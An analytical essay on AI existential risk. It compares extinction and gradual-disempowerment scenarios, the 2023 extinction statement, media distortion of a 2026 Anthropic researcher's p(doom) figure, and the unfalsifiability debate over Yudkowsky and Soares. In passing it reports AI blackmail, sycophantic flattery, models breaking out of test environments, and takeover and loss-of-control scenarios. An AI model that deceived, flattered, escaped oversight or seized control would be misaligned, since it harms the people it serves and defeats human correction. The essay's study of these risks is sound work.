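Every state so far has needed people, so the evidence comes from partial examples. The most useful is the rentier state, which gets much of its income from oil or a similar source and so depends less on its citizens. Such governments can often buy the loyalty of elites and the army without giving the public much say. Norway, however, was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that strong institutions can survive a large oil income. The comparison is still imperfect, because Norway needs Norwegians to run its ministries, hospitals and army, while a fully automated state would not need its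 citizens for this work.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that Kulveit and colleagues' scenario leaves out politics. In Jedlička's reading, the feedback they describe only makes things worse, and society slides towards disaster without meaningful opposition. Jedlička expects people to react to what they think AI will do to them, perhaps with major social conflict before the most advanced systems arrive.

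Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance. They argue that people who tried to protect human influence in one area would face pressure from other areas, and that countries that gave up the economic benefits of AI might lose ground to those that didn't. These are good reasons to think resistance could fail, but they don't show that it would. Jedlička is right that a serious political conflict could send events in a direction neither side has described.

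### Decisive and accumulative risk

The speed of a catastrophe is separate from its endpoint, although the RAND scenarios are mostly sudden and the Kulveit scenario is slow. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguishes two routes to the same endpoint, an existential catastrophe in Ord's sense. The "decisive" hypothesis is that a superintelligent system causes the catastrophe through an abrupt, large-scale event. The "accumulative" hypothesis is that many smaller disruptions weaken society until a further shock causes a permanent collapse.

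Kasirzadeh illustrates the second route with a story set in 2040. Manipulation, insecure devices, surveillance and mass unemployment, none of which looked existential by itself, have already damaged economies and public trust. A cyberattack then causes blackouts across three continents. Markets crash, people riot, and divided governments can't organise a joint response. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

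Kasirzadeh's scenario is gradual, but it differs from gradual disempowerment as Kulveit and colleagues describe it. It ends with the electricity failing, while in theirs the power stations might work perfectly for an economy that no longer serves people.

Kasirzadeh quotes a passage where Ord limits the term to "a single decisive event", so that several smaller events don't count even if together they do as much harm. Read strictly, this excludes a slow loss of control, no matter how much of humanity's potential it destroyed, unless someone could identify the decisive moment.

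The accumulative hypothesis also needs an account of why a collapse would be permanent. Kasirzadeh responds to the objection that past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity by arguing that today's world is far more interconnected, as COVID-19 showed. The pandemic is good evidence that a crisis can spread everywhere but does little to show that the world couldn't recover from one. In The Debrief's *Navigating Humanity's Greatest Challenge Yet*, Kasirzadeh says there is no inherent reason to think the accumulative hypothesis less likely than the decisive one, but acknowledges that it needs further support.

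### What follows from the endpoint

Much of the difference between the two 2025 studies follows from what each group was trying to prevent.

| | RAND: extinction | Kulveit and colleagues: permanent disempowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Whether anyone would survive a particular disaster | Whether people still influence the economy, culture and the state |
| Disciplines | Natural sciences, engineering, mathematics | Economics, political science, sociology, anthropology and others |
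| Time to act | Before AI has all four capabilities | Before the loss of influence becomes irreversible |
| Remedies | Fewer nuclear weapons, better pandemic surveillance, limits on chemicals that heat the planet | Limits on AI's authority and ownership of assets, taxes on AI revenue, stronger democratic processes |

The point of no return for disempowerment could come well before any deaths. Kulveit and colleagues quote an earlier estimate by Critch of a 50 per cent chance that humanity would gradually hand control of the Earth to AI in a way that led to extinction. Critch assigned 40 of those 50 percentage points to a handover between 2030 and 2040, and expected the last humans to die between 2040 and 2050. If those dates are right, a government that waited for deaths to rise could act ten years too late.

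Familiar economic figures could also be misleading. Kulveit and colleagues present a simplified model in which wages rise at first as AI takes over more tasks, then collapse before AI can do all of them. They propose new measures, such as AI's share of GDP, the share of major corporate decisions that AI mostly makes, and the share of popular culture that people create. Sienicki and Sienicki separate the influence people have now from the chance that they will lose it permanently. The proposed measures mainly track current influence. They could show less human influence in a country that delegates thousands of decisions to AI but can take them back next year than in one that delegates fewer but can't reverse any.

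*Who's in Charge?* (2026) examines patterns of disempowerment in individuals' real conversations with chatbots. It doesn't count deferring to AI as disempowerment by itself, which is sensible, since people also defer to doctors. It suggests that these patterns could affect wider society because people working with AI may outcompete people working alone. If their work reflects human values less well, so will a growing share of important work. This could be an early stage of gradual disempowerment, but conversations with chatbots can't show whether a society's loss of influence is permanent.

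The disciplines may grow closer. Kulveit and colleagues suggest borrowing from systems ecology, and *The Ecology of AI Risk* (Geist, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) derives three indicators of AI risk from ecological models of populations and ecosystems. Alvin Moon, one of its co-authors, also worked on RAND's extinction study.

### Could one study count against the other?

Proof that AI could never kill the last few thousand people would not affect the main argument of *Gradual Disempowerment*. It would weaken only the further claim by Kulveit and colleagues that disempowerment could plausibly lead to extinction.

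The Existential Risk Observatory argues that RAND should have considered control first. In 1940 the Netherlands, a country of 9 million people, surrendered after the bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150. The Observatory argues that an AI system could likewise take power by killing very few people, and would then have unlimited time to kill the rest. A commenter objected that this changes the question, because RAND deliberately limited its study to methods of extinction.

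RAND was entitled to choose a narrow question, but its answer depends on how free people are to resist. Vermeer treats isolated communities and international monitoring as obstacles to extinction, and a government controlled by AI could remove both. The Dutch example supports only part of the Observatory's argument. It shows that a conqueror can take control without killing most of the population, but not that such control would last, because the Netherlands was free again in 1945.

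Gradual disempowerment could also give AI much of what RAND thinks it would need to cause extinction. An economy with automated factories, power stations and armies would give AI control over key physical systems and the ability to run without human maintainers. AI that dominated culture would be well placed to persuade people. It might still lack the objective of causing extinction, but the famine Critch and Tsimerman describe doesn't require that objective. Evidence for the early steps described in *Gradual Disempowerment* would therefore make RAND's findings less reassuring.

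Both groups could be reassured if robots remained unable to run power stations and supply chains without people, because AI would then lack one of RAND's four requirements and institutions would still need human workers.

### Where the advice conflicts

Vermeer rejects shutting down AI development as a precaution, because people care about its benefits and shouldn't give them up to avoid a highly uncertain catastrophe. He supports AI safety research, which would also reduce smaller and more certain harms. Kulveit and colleagues don't call for a shutdown either, but they acknowledge that limiting AI's influence will often mean giving up some of its value. A company that kept people in charge of important decisions might be following their advice, but medicine might progress more slowly as a result.

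The more serious conflict is over who should hold power. Kasirzadeh recommends centralised control for decisive risks, modelled on nuclear non-proliferation, and a network of separate monitoring bodies for accumulative ones. She thinks governments can combine the two. But a state powerful enough to watch every laboratory and data centre could also watch its citizens, and mass surveillance is one of the accumulating harms in her scenario. Kulveit and colleagues likewise fear that an automated security service could make effective protest impossible.

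Critch and Tsimerman accept that someone must have the power to prevent an omnicide, but leave open who it should be. Preventive measures differ in how much control they would give a government over people. Testing sewage for new diseases would give it little, while reading everyone's messages to find potential terrorists would give it a great deal. Someone who judged these measures only by whether they help prevent extinction might approve both.

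### A sentence that everyone could sign

Two years before the RAND study, many of the people worried about these different futures signed the same one-sentence statement. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) listed Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind among the signatories. The statement said that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", and gave pandemics and nuclear war as risks of similar importance.

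The statement gave no date, probability or cause, and proposed no particular action. People who feared a sudden takeover, a terrorist attack or the slow replacement of human workers could all sign it. The Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority*, which shares an author with *Gradual Disempowerment*, says that extinction could follow quickly from a rogue AI or happen more gradually, and could be more likely than not.

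HOLO's *AI Poses Extinction Risk, Industry Leaders Warn in Open Letter* reports that Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, told the New York Times that the organisers kept the statement short to unite experts who might disagree on specifics. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) quotes the preamble, which said that people could find it difficult to voice concerns about the most severe risks. According to their announcement, *Statement on AI Extinction*, the organisers hoped the statement would make such risks more acceptable to debate in public.

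There is a good case for this kind of agreement, which the legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls "incompletely theorised" because people accept a conclusion without sharing the reasons for it. Residents of a town can vote for a flood wall even if some worry about the river and others about the sea. In 2023 the organisers wanted to establish that extinction from AI deserved serious discussion, and people could agree on that without sharing a scenario. A detailed account of how AI might kill everyone would probably have lost signatures from people who found it implausible.

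But people who agree to reduce a risk eventually have to choose which danger to guard against. Altman and Hassabis, who run companies that build advanced AI, signed the statement, and someone who wanted those companies to stop could have signed it too. Nobody could later show that either company had broken a commitment, because the statement didn't contain one. The number of signatures also isn't evidence for any particular scenario, since each signatory may have found the others' fears far-fetched.

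The statement's choice of the word "extinction" also affected research. Vermeer quotes the statement at the start of his Scientific American article, and his team took the word literally. The Observatory complained that the resulting study had overlooked loss of control. The statement hadn't mentioned loss of control either, and it also left out permanent disempowerment that people survive, as does the narrow definition by Swoboda and colleagues.

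The organisers could have made the statement more precise by keeping the sentence and inviting each signatory to add which outcome they feared, by when, and what they wanted governments or companies to do. Readers would still have seen that the coalition existed, but also where its members disagreed.

### What counts as "AI safety"

Many people would have objected to the priority itself. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* recommends that policymakers and researchers spend most of their time on more urgent AI risks, while accepting that developers will eventually have to deal with the existential ones. In a 2023 interview that Kasirzadeh cites, Hinton said his concerns were different from those of Timnit Gebru, a researcher known for work on AI ethics, because hers were not "existentially serious".

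In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue against limiting the field to catastrophic risks. They find that researchers often describe AI safety as the prevention of harm in general, but in practice tend to use the term for catastrophic risks from future systems. They propose counting research as AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce any harm from AI, including bias, loss of privacy and economic damage. The field's boundary influences who gets funding, what researchers read and whom governments consult as experts. Harding and Kirk-Giannini want people to judge work on each harm on its merits, whether or not the harm is catastrophic.

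Gradual disempowerment is a strong example in their favour. Kulveit and colleagues think wages, taxes and surveillance are areas in which humanity could lose control of its future, but research on them would look marginal if AI safety meant only keeping a dangerous machine under control. Kasirzadeh describes a similar problem, "risk fragmentation", in which separate frameworks for social and existential risks leave gaps where dangers can build up unnoticed.

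But the broad meaning makes it harder to hold companies to their promises. A company could truthfully announce that it had doubled its spending on AI safety even if it used all the extra money to stop a chatbot from swearing. Under the narrow meaning, that announcement would be false. Harding and Kirk-Giannini's definition seems better for deciding who belongs in the field, but a company that reports its safety spending should also say how much went on preventing extinction and how much on preserving human control.

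## The ten per cent claim of September 2026

The 2023 statement on extinction gave no probability or date. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10 per cent. Within two days, journalists had attributed the figure to someone else, changed the deadline to 2030 and added a condition about safeguards.

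### Three posts on X

Hubinger was replying to Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had spent three years training AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. On 8 September Coxon resigned and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" by racing to build self-improving superintelligence. Hubinger picked out Coxon's statement that AI's developers sincerely think the technology "could kill us all by the end of the decade". *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026) reproduced the whole thread.

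Coxon gave no probability in the thread. The sentence is about other people's beliefs, and "could" doesn't specify how likely they think the outcome is. Someone who put the chance at one in a thousand might agree with it. The deadline is also slightly unclear, since a decade can end with 2029 or 2030.

Hubinger replied within hours that Coxon was correct. "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade," he wrote in a post reproduced in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (Marcus, 2026). He added that Anthropic was trying its best but didn't yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence. The British radio station Gaydio quoted another post in which he wrote that "the risk from present models is low". He worried that AI would build smarter versions of itself until it reached superintelligence.

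Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's research on how to supervise AI systems that may become smarter than people, then posted a statement in a personal capacity. *Are We Cooked?* (Revkin, 2026) reproduces it in full. Marks wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction "(or similarly bad outcomes)", and that this could happen "in the next few years".

| | Outcome | Window | Probability | Whose belief |
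|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coxon | AI kills "us all" | By the end of the decade | None | "The people building AI" |
| Hubinger | AI kills all humans | The next decade | More than 10% | His own |
| Marks | Extinction "or similarly bad outcomes" | The next few years | None | "AI developers" |

Hubinger's claim is the only one with a number, and the number is a minimum, so he could think the risk is 11 per cent or 60 per cent. He almost certainly meant the chance that AI does kill everyone, but read strictly, "it" could refer to AI becoming able to do so. Fortune (2026) left this reading open by reporting a greater than 10 per cent chance "it could happen".

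He could agree with Coxon and still use a longer period. If the annual hazard were constant, a 10 per cent risk over ten years would mean a risk of about 4.4 per cent by the end of 2030, which is enough to justify the word "could".

### How the wording changed

Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quoted the three statements side by side, but other outlets merged them. The headline of Chen (2026), *10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon*, combined Hubinger's number with Coxon's name and deadline, although the article itself quotes Hubinger correctly.

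The new date more than doubles the implied annual risk, from about 1.05 per cent (10 per cent over ten years) to about 2.4 per cent (10 per cent over the 4.3 years to the end of 2030). If the annual risk stayed at the higher level after 2030, the risk over the full ten years would be about 22 per cent.

The presenter Geoff Bennett shortened the claim further in a PBS NewsHour interview carried by the public station TPT. He mentioned a "roughly 10 percent chance" that AI could end humanity, gave no time frame, and seemed to credit the figure to Coxon. Briefly's *Shut It Down* got the number right but described Hubinger as a former Anthropic researcher. That mistake matters, since people took Hubinger's post seriously partly because he still worked there.

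Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'*, dropped "more than" and reported that the 10 per cent applied "without proper safeguards". Hubinger's post contains no such condition. If there is an even chance that companies will adopt proper safeguards, and these would remove the danger, a 10 per cent risk without safeguards is a 5 per cent risk overall. Maxwell may have meant something different, that Hubinger was worried about future systems and not present ones.

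The strangest change probably came from translation. Red Hot Cyber, an Italian cybersecurity site, quoted Hubinger as thinking that the percentage "will exceed 10% within the next decade". This wording would allow the risk to be tiny today and pass 10 per cent only in 2036, and it gives no date for extinction.

Some reports changed the claim. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) described "a non-zero chance", which could mean one in a billion. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*, left out Marks's "similarly bad outcomes". Nolan also called Hubinger's figure close to the 10 per cent in AI Impacts' 2022 survey, but that survey question covered severe disempowerment as well as extinction and had no time limit. A researcher who saw a 10 per cent chance of humanity losing control in the year 2200 could have given that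 answer and still thought Hubinger's claim absurd.

The Rundown AI's *Anthropic exit raises doubts about its safety message* did notice that Hubinger's forecast covered a longer period than Coxon's warning.

More careful posts would have prevented only some of these errors. Hubinger's sentence was already the most exact of the three, yet journalists altered it most. No wording can stop a headline writer from naming the wrong person. "The end of the decade" and "the next decade" are easy to confuse, though, and "by September 2036" would have been much harder to turn into 2030. It would also have helped to put the outcome, date and number in one sentence that made sense when quoted alone.

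### Hinton, Musk and Amodei

Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* noted that Hubinger's view was not new and listed estimates from better-known people. Geoffrey Hinton has estimated a 10 to 20 per cent chance that AI causes human extinction, and Elon Musk has put the risk as high as 20 per cent. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Axios in 2025 that there was a 25 per cent chance of things going "really, really badly".

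The list doesn't show that Hinton's figure covers a much longer period, so the figures look like four answers to the same question, with Hubinger's perhaps the lowest. JLW Newsletter (2026) reports Hinton's figure as a 10 to 20 per cent chance within the next 30 years. The newsletter is a weak source, and it describes the outcome as "catastrophe" where Axios has "extinction", so the conversion below is only as reliable as that report.

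| | Stated risk | Outcome | Window | Annual hazard, if constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger | More than 10% | All humans killed | 10 years | More than 1.05% |
| Hinton | 10–20% | Extinction or catastrophe | 30 years | 0.35–0.74% |
| Musk | Up to 20% | Not defined | Not given | Unknown |
| Amodei | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | Not given | Unknown |

The midpoint of Hinton's range, 15 per cent, implies an annual hazard of about 0.54 per cent. Hubinger's minimum, 10 per cent over ten years, implies nearly twice that annual hazard, despite being the smaller figure. Over the same ten years, Hinton's midpoint would come to about 5 per cent.

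Converting Amodei's 25 per cent to an annual hazard requires guessing what period he meant. The hazard would be about 2.8 per cent a year over ten years, or about 0.3 per cent a year over a century. The outcome he meant is just as unclear. Windows Central called the 25 per cent Amodei's "PDOOM", under a headline about job losses, and reported that he had warned of double-digit unemployment in the same conversation. Some readers must have thought he was giving a 25 per cent chance of mass unemployment, which "really, really badly" doesn't obviously exclude.

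Axios also quoted Paul Christiano, who joined OpenAI's board that week. He wrote that if people build superintelligence "without more robust alignment", he expects them to lose control of it permanently, and that "most people could die" if that happens. This claim is conditional, so calculating an annual hazard from it would also require knowing how likely Christiano thinks it is that someone builds such a system, and when. The death of most people could also leave billions alive, so he might be extremely worried and still give a low probability for Hubinger's outcome.

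Hubinger's hazard is only an average, because he thinks present models carry little risk. Suppose the danger were zero for three years and then constant for the next seven. A total risk of 10 per cent would require a hazard of about 1.5 per cent a year over those seven years, and the risk by the end of 2030 would be roughly 2 per cent. The "10 per cent by 2030" in Chen's headline would overstate that risk by a factor of five.

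Hubinger's estimate is high even among people who specialise in AI. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2050 at 1.1 per cent. The technology has advanced very quickly since then, but the gap is a reason not to treat one person's figure as the opinion of the field. Similar figures from prominent people aren't independent evidence, since these people know each other's numbers.

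### The case against p(doom)

Axios discussed all these estimates under the name "p(doom)". The notation comes from probability theory, where P(A) is the probability of an event A. The term had appeared online by 2010, in a comment accusing an AI safety organisation of exaggerating the danger to raise money. AI safety researchers used it in a discussion in 2021, and it spread widely after OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022.

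Critics of the term "p(doom)" object to how easily its vagueness is missed, rather than to vagueness itself. If a friend tells you they are worried about AI, you know to ask what exactly they mean, but if they tell you their p(doom) is 40 per cent, you may think you already understand. Some people give a p(doom) of about zero even though they expect AI to kill nearly everyone, because they think it will keep a few thousand humans alive to study.

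A small online poll, mostly of people interested in effective altruism, asked respondents for the mildest scenario they would still call doom. About 80 per cent of the 21 who answered did not count disempowerment as doom. Assuming that someone builds artificial general intelligence, one participant put the chance of mass death at 15 per cent and the chance of disempowerment without mass death at 60 per cent. That person's p(doom) is 15 per cent on the majority's definition and 75 per cent if disempowerment counts. The sample is too small and self-selected to show how most people use the word, but it does show that people who have thought a lot about the subject use it to mean different things.

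This has led to the more serious charge that a low figure for extinction can be mistaken for a low figure for existential risk. AI might take over the galaxies humanity could have settled, and leave people in comfort on Earth with no say in anything beyond it. Many people wouldn't call that doom, but on Bostrom's definition it could still be an existential catastrophe. Someone might therefore put p(doom) at 20 per cent and the chance of an existential catastrophe at 90 per cent. If they tell the public only the first figure, they will sound much more hopeful than they are.

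The charge is weaker against people who never had Bostrom's definition in mind. In ordinary English, an existential threat to a country is one that could destroy it, and few people would say that a country had been destroyed because it never acquired an empire. But the same gap affects Hubinger's claim, because he gave a figure for the death of all humans and none for a permanent loss of control that people survive. Someone who heard "more than 10 per cent" could easily assume that the remaining 90 per cent or so covered only good outcomes, and Hubinger didn't say in his post whether he thinks so.

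### Forecasting something you can change

Another objection is that p(doom) encourages fatalism. Unlike weather forecasters, people who build AI can affect what they are predicting. If a man tells his wife there is an 8 per cent chance they will divorce within five years, she may take it as a sign that he isn't committed and raise her own estimate to 14 per cent, which then alarms him. Similarly, when the head of an AI company predicts that rivals won't slow down, the rivals learn that this company doesn't plan to slow down either. Coxon described something like this at Anthropic, where he said people believe that no one else will act responsibly and so feel they have to get there first.

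A low number can mislead too. Some people have a low p(doom) because they expect governments and companies to see the danger and stop in time. Anyone who hears only the number may conclude that there is no need to stop.

Defenders reply that a forecast can already account for what people are likely to do, and that one person's choices hardly change it. This is a good answer for most people, but it is less convincing for Hubinger, who leads research meant to reduce the probability he was estimating and works at a company that could decide to train its models more slowly.

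A forecaster could avoid much of the problem by giving two figures, such as, to invent an example, 20 per cent if companies keep racing and 4 per cent if governments enforce a slowdown. Readers could then see how much the forecaster thinks a slowdown would reduce the risk. Other critics would prefer to drop the number and ask which policy would be enough to prevent extinction. That question has its own difficulties, because a treaty, a company rule and a national law are very different policies, and none would reduce the risk to exactly zero.

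### What a rough number is good for

The best defence of p(doom) is that it shows when people's beliefs are very far apart. The difference between 0.1 and 50 per cent matters, even if the difference between 30 and 70 may not matter much. The host of a debate programme about AI reports that more than a third of guests reject the range from 10 to 90 per cent, either by giving a figure such as 0.1 per cent or by disputing the idea of a probability. In one debate, one speaker gave a figure above 90 per cent and the other a figure below 0.1, and the host thought this explained most of their disagreement about policy.

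No plausible choice of time window or definition would turn every estimate of 0.1 per cent into one of 50 per cent. The argument is weaker for smaller gaps, since the definition alone moved the poll participant's estimate from 15 to 75 per cent. The argument also helps only if the listener knows that the number is rough.

Even a rough number can matter to the person who holds it. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) admits that he has avoided the subject for fear of what would follow. He asks whether he could look his young grandson in the face without making a big effort to reduce the risk, if he came to believe that AI had a 30 per cent chance of killing everyone within five years. He notes that in some circles this isn't an extreme estimate. A 30 per cent chance over five years is an annual hazard of about 6.9 per cent, more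 than six times Hubinger's minimum.

Gowers also explains that he uses "x-risk" to mean extinction caused by AI, and "the probability of x-risk" to mean the probability of that extinction. Hardly anyone quoted in September did this. One of his figures is ambiguous, however. He writes that reducing the probability by 0.1 per cent would save more than eight million lives on average. This is right if the risk falls by 0.1 of a percentage point, say from 10 to 9.9 per cent. If it falls by a thousandth of its value, from 10 to 9.99 per cent, the reduction would save about 800,000 lives.

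### Numbers without data

In *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, Gold (2026), a software engineer, would have preferred Hubinger to give no number. Gold argues that most people who hear "10 per cent" from an alignment science lead will assume it is an expert estimate based on evidence. But nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI, and no field has a record of predicting one. By contrast, epidemiologists in the COVID-19 pandemic could draw on earlier outbreaks and well-understood biology. Hubinger finished university in 2019, and Gold thinks people who specialise in alignment often know too little about biology, infrastructure or government to judge whether AI could kill everyone.

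Gold is right about how the number sounds. Axios suggested that inside an AI company, a 10 per cent p(doom) can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about something unprecedented. People outside the industry hear it as they would hear Boeing's head of safety announce a one in ten chance that the next generation of aircraft would end in catastrophe. An aircraft engineer would base such a figure on crash records and test results. Hubinger did write "I personally think", which marks the figure as his own judgement, but a headline usually has room for little more than his job title and the percentage.

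Still, leaving the number out wouldn't remove the judgement behind it. Gold accepts that AI poses serious risks, that people should warn the public about them, and that subjective probabilities can help people compare and update their beliefs. But a government has to decide how much to spend on those risks, and "serious" could mean one in ten or one in ten thousand. Hubinger could have answered most of the objection by adding his main reasons, the range he considered plausible and what would change his mind.

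Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, is more concerned with what the number is supposed to measure. Benthall uses a standard formula from risk analysis:

R = H × E × V

Here R is the risk, H is the probability of a hazard such as a flood, E (exposure) is the value of whatever the flood could damage, and V (vulnerability) is how badly the flood would damage it. In the September warnings, the exposure is roughly all human lives. Benthall finds the other two terms undefined. "AI" covers a huge range of technology, and he quotes a narrower description of the hazard by the computer scientist Cal Newport: "long-horizon, dangerously equipped unsupervised LLM-powered agents", where an LLM is a large language model. Even this doesn't specify how long the horizon is, or how dangerous the equipment. (Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to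 Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, was reacting to Hubinger's post.)

Benthall then asks why people worry about AI when the direct cause of death would be something else. If someone used AI to design an extremely dangerous virus, the virus would be what killed people. If such a virus is possible, people might eventually invent it without AI, so the sensible response is to invest in public health and make such viruses harder to create. Whether a virus could kill everybody is also a question for virologists rather than for people who test language models.

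That last point is strong, and the RAND team approached the problem that way. But AI could still be an important indirect cause. A virus that people would otherwise have invented in 2060 is much more dangerous if AI lets them make it in 2030, before anyone has prepared, or lets thousands of people make it instead of a dozen. The formula also suits floods better than opponents. Unlike a flood, an AI system trying to gain control might look for the weakest point in people's defences, so its capabilities would partly determine how vulnerable they were.

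Benthall's simplest and best question is what counts as "similarly bad" to human extinction. Philosophers have answers. Greaves, for example, would count a permanent world dictatorship if it destroyed enough of the future's expected value. But Marks didn't choose one, and the choice affects who should study the problem. Hinton warned on the BBC that machines might come to dominate people as people dominate chickens. Benthall observes that this is a different danger, which calls for social scientists as well as experts on viruses. Benthall would also have them study whether people could cut off an AI system's supplies of energy and components.

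### What the speakers could be held to

Many people suspected that the warnings were marketing. Axios noted that Hubinger posted weeks before a share offering that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion. Marcus, a longstanding critic of the AI industry, argues that talk of extinction has brought AI companies billions of dollars in investment. Coxon answered in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had resigned two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested. That is a good defence of Coxon, but it doesn't cover colleagues who stayed. However, saying "we do not yet have a plan" would be a strange way for a company to attract investors.

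We can't tell from people's motives whether the claims are true, and the forecasts are hard to check. If humanity is alive in September 2036, that won't prove Hubinger wrong, because he may have thought survival almost 90 per cent likely. We also can't score his forecast for accuracy, because "more than 10 per cent" isn't a single probability.

The deadline in "within the next decade" also moves. If Hubinger repeats the sentence in 2031, it will be a new claim with a deadline in 2041, and someone could repeat it every year without ever reaching the deadline. With a fixed end date, readers could expect the figure to change. If the hazard were constant, a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe by September 2036 would fall to about 5 per cent in September 2031, provided the catastrophe hadn't already happened. If Hubinger's figure hadn't fallen by then, he would have to explain what had made the remaining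 years more dangerous.

Marks's wording is looser than Hubinger's. If a disaster killed a hundred million people, or AI quietly decided an election, Marks could argue that "similarly bad outcomes" covered it, and critics could argue that it didn't. His deadline of "the next few years" is just as vague.

Several of their other claims are about the present and are much easier to check. Hubinger wrote that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, so outsiders can ask for one and judge whatever the company publishes. He also wrote that AI's ability to improve itself "is happening faster than we thought", which he could show by publishing what Anthropic had expected and when. Marks wrote that models from several developers had broken out of test environments and into real companies, which the companies had confirmed.

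The warnings have already had political effects. Darren Jones, a former British minister, cited Hubinger when he called for a new multinational treaty on AI. Fortune complained that Coxon's warning didn't say what anyone should do about it, which is only partly fair. Coxon had suggested agreements between American companies to slow down, and said that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities. But he didn't say how long the ban should last or what should end it, so a government couldn't have adopted the ban as he described it.

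Coxon's central claim, about what the people building AI believe, could be tested now. Marcus considers him a credible witness to what people inside the two companies think, but a less credible one on how the wider world works. The public evidence so far is thin. Hubinger and Marks agreed with him, and 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter in July asking the US government to support tools for slowing AI development. The letter warns that AI could advance "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems", but it doesn't mention extinction. An anonymous survey of staff at OpenAI and Anthropic could ask for separate probabilities of extinction and permanent disempowerment by the end of 2030 and by the end of 2036. It could also record each person's seniority, to test Marks's claim that the most senior people are generally the most worried.

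## The dispute over whether predictions of doom can be tested

Unlike Hubinger, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares gave no deadline for the death of all humans in their September 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has warned about superintelligence for many years. Two months after the book came out, the founders of an AI company replied that its theory was unfalsifiable, meaning that no observation could show it to be wrong. A better definition could address part of their complaint, but not the most serious part.

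### What the book claims

Yudkowsky and Soares predict a precise outcome, the death of everyone on Earth, if anyone builds a superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques". By superintelligence they mean AI that is substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks.

The claim is about what would happen if someone built superintelligence using methods like today's. If governments banned such work, as Yudkowsky and Soares want, and humanity flourished, the claim could still be true.

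Soares and Yudkowsky give no date for their prediction. In *Are you suggesting that ChatGPT could kill us all?*, they write that AI will become smarter than people "eventually (we don't know when)". In *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, also on the book's website, they suggest that it might take another ten years or that a breakthrough might come tomorrow. Researchers can predict fairly well how some measures of performance improve with more computing power, but MIRI, in *Why expect smarter-than-human AI to be developed any time soon?*, calls attempts to say how much would produce superintelligence "almost purely speculative". To add a date, Yudkowsky and Soares would therefore have to claim knowledge they think nobody has.

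### The charge that nothing could refute it

In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) give the fullest version of the charge that predictions of doom can't be tested. They founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work, and they begin by noting that their critics expect that what the company is doing will destroy the world. They have an obvious interest in the answer, but that doesn't make their argument wrong.

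The theory they attack is about gradient descent, the process that repeatedly adjusts the numbers inside a neural network to improve its performance on training tasks. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to evolution, which favoured ancestors who survived and had children, but produced people who like ice cream. They expect training to give AI unpredictable preferences too, and a powerful enough AI to kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing those preferences.

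The critics' argument has roughly five steps:

1. A prediction about future AI is credible only if it follows from a theory that evidence supports.
2. This theory is about training methods that companies already use, so it should make predictions about today's models.
3. Today's models show no sign of alien motives.
4. Yudkowsky and Soares explain away good behaviour, so good behaviour can never count against them.
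5. The theory is therefore unfalsifiable in practice, and gives us no good reason to expect extinction.

The third step concerns six kinds of behaviour that Yudkowsky and Soares list in an online appendix. They include blackmail by the model Claude Opus 4, the chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler", and ChatGPT flattering its users after an update. Barnett and colleagues answer that all of this behaviour is rare and distinctly human, as when Grok named itself after a person.

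For the fourth step, they quote a passage in which Yudkowsky and Soares say that an AI's friendly words are weak evidence about its motives, because its developers trained it to say such things. Barnett and colleagues compare this to suspecting that a coworker's homemade cookies are part of a plot to poison the office, which would be silly without specific evidence. The comparison is only partly fair, because nobody has repeatedly trained the coworker to seem harmless. If a company hired people purely for how friendly they seemed at interview, their friendliness would tell you less.

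Barnett and colleagues' claim that the theory makes no testable predictions is also in tension with their claim that it would "most naturally predict" AI systems plotting to kill everyone, which people rarely see. If the second claim is right, the theory made a prediction that failed, so it is probably false rather than unfalsifiable. They could answer that Yudkowsky and Soares reinterpret the theory whenever the evidence goes against it. That is a reasonable complaint about how two people argue, but someone else could hold the same theory and accept that the evidence counts against it.

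Two of Barnett and colleagues' other objections don't depend on testability. One is that evolution can change only genes, while gradient descent adjusts the whole network directly, which gives developers much finer control. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of their essay replied that this control is coarse in practice, because developers choose a fairly simple measure of success and see what works.

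The other disagreement is about how many chances people will have. Yudkowsky and Soares think engineers must succeed on the first try, because methods they test on weak AI have to keep working once AI is strong enough to kill everyone. Barnett and colleagues expect a long period in between, when AI can resist control in some situations but can't take over, much as Microsoft is hard to shut down but couldn't conquer the world. People could use that period to find and fix problems.

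### What weaker systems can show

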